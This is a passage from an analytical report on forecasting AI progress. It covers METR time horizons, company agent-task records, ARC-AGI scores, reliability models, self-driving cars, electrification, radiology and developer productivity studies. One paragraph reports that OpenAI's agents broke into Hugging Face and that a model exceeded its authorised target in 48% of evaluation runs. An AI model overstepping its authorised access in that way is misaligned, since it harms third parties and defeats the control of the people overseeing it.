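METR also acknowledges that its task suite is small. The result depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length, and METR says the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed METR's estimate at the time of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. But going from 8 hours to 20 takes only 1.3 doublings, or about five months if the doubling time is four months. The problems METR acknowledges therefore do little to weaken a forecast that relies on the slope, provided that the errors affect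 old and new models alike.

### What a statistical reanalysis changed

In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve where METR assumes a straight line, and found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. In a fuller version of their model, they also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

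To check whether this was an improvement, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from curves fitted to the other four. Both new versions predicted better than METR's approach on all twelve measures.

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4, and some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, it matched METR's chart with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). They argue that METR's chart tracks ability on these tasks well, even where its values in minutes are wrong, and they do not challenge the exponential growth.

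They also found that repeated attempts add little information. If a model's attempts at the same task were independent, they would all have the same result in about 60% of cases, but the actual share was 83%. A model usually either succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt, so the choice of tasks matters even more.

Witkin's main criticism is of that choice, which Nguyen and Fithian do not test in their reanalysis because they assume that METR's tasks are representative. They mention two cases where the method fails. METR found that the time people need hardly predicts AI's success at understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues reported the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If the length of a task hardly affects AI's chance of success, there is no clear length at which AI succeeds half the time, so a time horizon for that work means little.

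### What OpenAI and Google recorded

AI companies can observe how their models do on tasks that staff need done anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined the tasks its research staff, including managers and people who build infrastructure, gave to coding agents from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excluded much of the work that is hardest to judge, so even these records overrepresent checkable tasks.

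OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

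Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used this chart and OpenAI's to estimate the length of task that each company's agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own data implies because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use.

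Naam compared the actual horizons with those expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. The expected horizon was about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the actual one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the actual one. The forecast in *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap may come from the conversion, which extends METR's measurements to models METR had not measured. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May, about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Another part may come from how the companies estimate human time. Naam notes that an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced staff, this alone could reduce the gap to a factor of 3.3. The full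 gap still matters to anyone who wants to know when AI can replace those experts.

A tool with a short 80% horizon can also be very useful. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These are hypothetical answers from people who build such agents, but few would answer this way about a tool that only occasionally saved them 15 minutes.

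### A delay or a slower trend

If AI performance on the test and in real work both double every four months, the ratio between them stays constant. By the catch-up formula from the start of the report, a 33-fold gap causes a delay of 20 months, and a 41-fold gap causes a delay of 21 months. The hundredfold error in *AI 2027* would cause a delay of only 27 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic and notes that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. His argument for much slower progress depends on his further claim that the gap is widening.

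If the test doubles every d₁ months and real work every d₂ months, a gap that starts at g₀ becomes, after t months:

g(t) = g₀ × 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂)

The next table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI, a 16-minute horizon on real work and a 33-fold gap, and assumes that the horizon on the test keeps doubling every four months. The last column shows the time until AI completes 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, with 80% success.

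| Doubling time for real work | Gap after one year | Time to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33× | 37 months |
| 8 months | 93× | 74 months |
| 12 months | 132× | 111 months |

AI would reach that level on the test in 17 months. If the gap stays constant, the date moves from early 2028 to late 2029, but if the doubling time on real work is 12 months, it moves to 2036. The date therefore depends far more on whether the gap is growing than on whether it is 10-fold or 40-fold.

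Naam's evidence that the gap is growing comes from OpenAI, since Google published data for only one period. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But that trend predicts only about one doubling in four months, so the gap would only have doubled even if the horizon on real work had not grown at all. A change in what staff asked of their agents could easily produce a difference of that size.

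OpenAI's published percentages cover a longer period, from March to October. We can fit METR's formula to them by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. This gives the length of task that agents completed at each success rate:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 h | 5.7 h | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2.2 h | 5.0 months |
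| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The time horizon on real work kept pace with METR's trend of about one doubling every four months when measured at 35% success, but fell far behind at 80%, as Naam says. The results differ because agents improved most on longer tasks between March and October, so success rates fell less steeply with task length in October. This lengthens the horizon much more at low success rates than at high ones.

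The first row is much more reliable than the last. OpenAI observed the 35% success rate in October directly, but the 80% horizons of 13 and 16 minutes are extrapolated from four percentages that are all below 50%, on tasks that all take at least two hours. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the doubling time at 80% would be less than eight months. If they had completed 44% of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have shrunk since March. Naam worked from charts with more task lengths, so his estimate may be less sensitive to such small changes. The published percentages are good evidence that agents got better at real research tasks about as fast as METR's trend, but poor evidence of how fast they became reliable.

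### Whether changes in the tasks hide the trend

Staff choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as agents improve. OpenAI warned of this in its November update, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's September report had already found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this change, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

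Suppose a company's agents complete 50% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and four in five requests are routine. The overall success rate is 42%. Later the agents complete 70% and 25%, but because staff now trust them with more, only two in five requests are routine. The overall rate is then 43%, almost unchanged, even though the agents have become much better at both kinds of task.

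The bias can also make progress look faster than it is. OpenAI's September report found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help, and iXBT gives a success rate of 72% for technical questions. In a group made up only of monitoring tasks (79% success) and infrastructure work (43%), the average success rate would rise from 50% to 61% if monitoring grew from a fifth of the group to half, even if the models did not improve.

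Impossible requests affect horizons at high success rates most. If one request in ten is impossible, agents must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that divides the 80% horizon by almost three, but the 50% horizon by only 1.4. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says the uncertainty about its size does not change his conclusions much. Impossible requests would make the gap widen only if their share rose. Staff who trust their agents more may well make more such requests, so the 80% horizon could stagnate while the models improve.

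OpenAI's totals therefore can't distinguish a delay from a slower trend, because the net effect of the changing tasks could be in either direction. A direct comparison would give old and new models the same work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, did this. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

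The choice of tasks cannot explain this difference, though it might explain the one in OpenAI's records. The newer model made people faster at a realistic research engineering task, which is evidence that progress carries over to at least some real work. But the pilot covered only one task, which a computer can score by timing the script, so it doesn't show whether newer models help as much with work that people have to judge.

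## Whether today's failures disappear as systems improve

Critics of AI tend to treat its failures as limits of the technology, while trend forecasters expect the next model to fix them. Either can be right about a particular failure. Some failures fade as models improve generally, without anyone trying to fix them. Others persist until researchers invent a new method. Still others become rarer with each model but remain too common for models to work unsupervised.

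| Failure | Evidence that would identify it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fades with general progress | The error rate falls from model to model on fresh test items, without special training or tools | Needing specially worded requests |
| Needs a new method | The error rate stays flat while other scores rise, then drops when a new technique arrives | Sustained reasoning before o1 |
| Shrinks but stays too frequent | The error rate falls steadily but is still far above what the job allows | Self-driving cars in the 2010s |

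Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* gives the example of sustained reasoning. OpenAI's o1 could follow a long chain of reasoning because it was trained in a new way, not because it was bigger. A sceptic who said that larger models alone would not produce this ability would have been right, but wrong to expect it to stay out of reach for long.

Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, is harder to classify. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than its predecessor, Argon, but has a higher hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon leads a combined test of recall and hallucination, with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. These results are compatible, because a model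 that recalls more facts can earn a higher combined score even if it guesses more often when it lacks the answer. Marcus suspects that current methods may not fix hallucination. Comparing two models can't settle that, but it shows that hallucination doesn't always fall when general ability rises.

A failure can also come from how people have set up a system, and it can then disappear quickly without a better model. Second Thoughts lists troubleshooting an underperforming team among the jobs that nobody could hand to an AI. One reader replied that a model with access to the team's email and chat history would probably do it well.

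### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that people can solve but AI systems, at least at first, mostly cannot. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the original, and the ARC Prize Foundation publishes its successors. In ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize announced in March 2025, the solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid.

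Early models solved almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public competition in 2025 drew 1,455 teams and that the best entry scored 24%. It describes the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises a program for a single puzzle in response to feedback, as the year's main development. In December a refinement system from the company Poetiq reached 54% on the test's verified leaderboard, according to IntuitionLabs, which also gives 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for that model in July. The competition used its own hidden puzzles, so its 24% isn't strictly comparable with the later scores. The order of events suggests that progress on ARC-AGI-2 first required new methods, and that ordinary progress then produced much of the remaining gain.

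ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. Every model scored below 1% at launch. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what information the model keeps between moves.

| Model | Harness | Score |
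|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison because the two models used different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the record rose eightfold.

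The adapter's effect is a measured example of a failure caused by the setup. Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with Sol, without any change to the model. Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but that harnesses built specifically for the benchmark are not.

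ARC Prize also misjudged which weakness would last. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI could solve. On the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### What fast gains on a published weakness show

These results refute the claim that language models could never learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. They are much weaker evidence that weaknesses nobody has published will also disappear, because once a test exists, developers can work to raise their scores and practise on its public examples. In March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, the best models still scored below 1% on the new ARC-AGI-3. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 had not carried over to ARC-AGI-3, although models improved on ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

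Developers can also fix a weakness on a test they wrote themselves. OpenAI built an evaluation after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a failure OpenAI knew about, but the evaluation doesn't measure how Astra behaves in situations OpenAI did not think to test.

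Second Thoughts compares today's AI to a robot that wins gold medals in skiing, gymnastics and swimming but has never played a sport with an opponent. Its medals are little evidence of how well it would play tennis. ARC Prize notes a similar limitation of its own test, whose games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

Scores often don't show why a model fails. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. The comparison can distinguish a model that misreads the board from one that reads it correctly but infers the wrong rule. If one mistake recurs in successive models while other mistakes disappear, fixing it probably requires a new method.

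### Success half the time

In his reply to the Mythos result of May 2026, Marcus mainly objects to METR's chart on the grounds that "the key problem with GenAI has been reliability", which a 50% success rate does not measure. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the work. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and checking the result take c hours. If the person redoes every failed task, using the AI saves time on average when c is less than p × T. For a 16-hour task with a 50% success rate, instructing and checking must take less than eight hours.

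When an AI's work goes unchecked, the cost of a mistake matters more. If each task saves an amount S and each failure costs L, the AI is worth using only if its failure rate is below S ÷ L. When a failure costs a thousand times what a task saves, the AI has to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Marcus's objection is therefore much stronger for unsupervised work than for work that someone can check cheaply.

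### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate horizons at high success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon, h, as its half-life:

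p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two such days in a row. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any success rate p is h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5). The last two columns show the time until the horizon at p reaches today's 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 16 h | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Every 4 months |
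|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5.2 h | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.4 h | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 min | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 83 seconds | 66 months | 38 months |

On this model, making failures ten times rarer takes about 3.3 more doublings. Reliability arrives late, but it does arrive if the trend continues.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The older-suite values for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

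| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older suite | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer suite | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5.2 h | 3 to 4 h | at most 0.25 |

The two results for Opus 4.5 show how noisy a single ratio is, but all four are below 0.32. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve to METR's data:

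p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. Hamilton found values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, which means the risk of failure is highest early in a task and then declines. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, much closer to the measured ratios. The 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, so it falls from the 14 minutes in the table to 50 seconds.

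This also makes reliability improve more slowly. On short tasks, each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate in Ord's original model, but divides it by only 1.5 when k = 0.6. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, agents would complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time after about eight months in the original model and about two years in the revised one. A forecaster who is right about METR's trend can therefore still expect dependable agents much too early.

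Nobody knows which curve holds at a 99% success rate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that METR's implies a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR's suite has too few tasks to show which is right. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Even a perfect result on METR's roughly 230 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.3%.

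A model's repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail, so an average success rate can also make a dependable tool look unreliable. If a model always completes four fifths of a company's tasks and always fails the rest, its success rate is 80%, but staff who learn which tasks it can do can rely on it for most of the work. Retrying a failed task, however, would rarely help.

### Self-driving cars

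In the 2007 Urban Challenge, cars drove themselves around a simulated town among human drivers. By 2010 Google had prototypes on public roads, with a person behind the wheel to take over in tricky situations. Brooks recalls that Chris Urmson, who later led Google's project, hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence.

*Tesla Settles Another Fatality Case Out of Court*, a discussion on an investors' forum, lists some predictions about self-driving cars by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. In January 2016 he expected that within about two years a Tesla in New York would be able to drive itself to its owner in Los Angeles. That June he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said complete autonomy, safer than a human driver, was less than two years away. In October he promised a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to Times Square by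 the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. Tesla missed all three dates, as well as a later target of a million robotaxis by 2020.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Fortune (2018) described it as probably the first death involving a self-driving vehicle. Uber paused all its tests.

Human drivers are a high standard for any replacement to meet. In the areas where Google's sister company Waymo operates, they have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is more than 10,000 hours of driving. A car that completed 99% of one-hour trips without injuring anyone would do well in a demonstration but would have about a hundred times as many injury crashes as human drivers.

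Waymo now reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. These figures, published in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), cover 271 million driverless miles in five American cities up to June 2026. They come from the company itself and only from cities where it chose to operate, so they don't show how its cars would do everywhere, but the gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

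Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 by 2026, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* examines data from California's regulator, which show 1.5 million driverless rides in the state in September. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there, so the service can be expensive to run even if the cars drive safely.

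### The bet between Lee and Avent

In November 2010 the writer Ryan Avent predicted that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Timothy Lee bet him $500 that on her sixteenth birthday, in 2026, it would not be "possible and legal" for someone without a licence to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three to four hours later. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) required the car to be generally available to buy or to hire as a taxi, which ruled out research prototypes and limited trials. Nobody could help guide it from inside or remotely.

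Lee won in March 2026. The terms required more than the existence of driverless taxis, because a service limited to individual cities could not make the journey even if it operated in both Washington and Philadelphia.

Lee had given four reasons for his scepticism. Cars still relied on people in difficult conditions, commercial products take longer than prototypes suggest, manufacturers would face large lawsuits, and regulators would be timid. He thought 16 years might be enough to overcome either the technical or the legal obstacles, but not both in succession. He and Avent revisited the bet on the podcast *AI Summer*, and the episode notes describe Lee as "right for the wrong reasons". Regulation had mattered less than he expected, while logistics and the long tail of rare situations had mattered more.

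Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes the programmer Jeff Atwood's still-open bet that major American cities won't have fully autonomous cars by 2030. Waymo already carries passengers in some of those cities, so the result may depend on what counts as fully autonomous.

Sceptics conclude from this history that an impressive demonstration can precede a dependable product by well over a decade, and that the people building a technology can be badly wrong about when it will be ready. Trend forecasters reply that errors did become rare enough for cars to drive without anyone at the wheel, and that anyone who took the failures of 2018 as permanent was wrong too. Steady improvement was good evidence that driverless taxis would come but a poor guide to when they would arrive, because the early demonstrations did not show how rare errors had to become.

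The long delay is most relevant to other work in which a mistake does immediate harm. AI that drafts code can be useful long before it is dependable, because a programmer can test the code before using it. An agent that sends payments or changes a live database without approval needs reliability closer to a self-driving car's, because nobody reviews its actions before they take effect.

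## How long better capability takes to change the economy

Even a dependable technology changes little until people rearrange their work around it. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. Their best-known precedent is factory electrification. We know when its steps happened, so we can compare its timeline with AI's.

### Factory electrification, 1881 to 1929

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and two years later the first electric motors were driving factory machines, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* But in 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, as Paul David (1990) noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. They took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. By 1929 their share was about 78%, according to Devine (1983).

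Narayanan recounts that factories gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged them. A steam engine drove every machine through a single shaft that ran the length of the building. Replacing that shaft with a motor for each machine often required a new building, and David argues that owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. Productivity growth finally sped up in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing.

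The dates roughly fit a single S-curve. On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption (the share that has switched divided by the share that has not) grow exponentially. For electric motors, the odds were about 1 to 19 in 1899 and reached even around 1919, doubling every 4.7 years. They then doubled about every 5.5 years until 1929. A forecaster in 1899 would have done better to use the growth in adoption than to look only at the 5% share and miss the change, or only at how good motors had become and expect it much too soon.

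### The productivity J-curve

A useful technology can make an economy seem less productive at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) traces this to investments that official statistics mostly miss, such as redesigning a process or retraining staff. Statisticians count the wages paid for that work as a cost, but they don't count the better process as output. The table shows the effect using invented numbers for a firm with 100 workers.

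| Period | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Goods made | Goods per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| During | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.9 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.2 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. If the statisticians had valued the reorganisation at ten goods, they would have recorded no fall and then a rise of 20%. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) conclude that official figures understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later. On a chart, measured productivity forms a J shape, dipping and then climbing past its starting point.

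They estimate that correcting for such investments puts US productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the difference had built up by 2004, so the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the next 13 years. In 2018 they found that AI's effect on the statistics was small but growing.

Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that AI is failing. But wasted spending on AI would cause the same dip, so people can use the theory to explain away any disappointing figure until someone measures what the spending has built.

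### Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He considered it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to The New Republic; both periods have now passed.

He was extending a real trend. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By February 2026 the American regulator, the FDA, had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won’t replace human workers* (2026). Radiologists use such software to find scans that need urgent attention, improve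 images and help summarise reports. A Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

The number of radiologists in the United States has nevertheless grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The Mayo Clinic employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business.

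Part of the explanation is that the software did worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Most models look for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Wide adoption also does not guarantee a benefit. The FDA approved an earlier generation of software, for computer-aided reading of mammograms, in 1998. Medicare began to pay extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer.

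Law and insurance also kept doctors involved. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone.

Radiologists also do more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time reading scans, though one reader of Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little else. Faster reading can also increase demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans, and imaging per insured patient in the US rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing.

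The other tasks and the extra demand would probably not have protected jobs by themselves. If AI had taken over all image reading while the total workload grew by 25%, hospitals would have needed only 80% as many radiologists (0.64 × 1.25). They hired more instead, mainly because the software couldn't do all the reading or wasn't allowed to.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In 2016 he mistakenly forecast the future of an occupation from a trend in one task. He may still be right about the direction, because a general model that could read any scan would remove one of the obstacles.

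### METR's trials with software developers

AI's effects should appear sooner in software, because programmers need no licence and can test what the AI produces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which they had contributed to for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

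| Who estimated AI's effect | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| Developers, in advance | −24% |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

In the study by Becker and colleagues, a task that would have taken developers 100 minutes took 119 with AI, but they believed it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The researchers warn that the result applies to experts working on mature code they know well, and is weak evidence about other settings or later models. The developers' misjudgment is the more lasting finding, because many claims about AI's usefulness come from asking people who use it.

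Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of surveyed developers said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

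Suppose AI saves no time on 60 hours of a developer's work and half the time on another 40 hours. The true saving is 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the developer keeps half of the

second group out of the trial, the trial covers 80 hours and finds a saving of 10 hours, or 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it cannot tell from the trial by how much.

Surveys suggest much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because AI can make people much faster at tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the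 smallest gains in value of any group.

### From more code to more software

Studies based on company records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

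AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods found average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and continued to rise with further use.

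Reviewers struggled to keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but the study does not measure the value of the extra code. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues treat the result as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

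AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated gain was 12%, which is not clearly different from zero. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the pattern resembles electrification, when new factories gained more from electric motors than old ones did.

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each adopter of AI coding tools with a similarly active developer a year earlier. The table shows output after adopting three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) as a multiple of output without them.

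| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, as an illustration, output at one stage would be:

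Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

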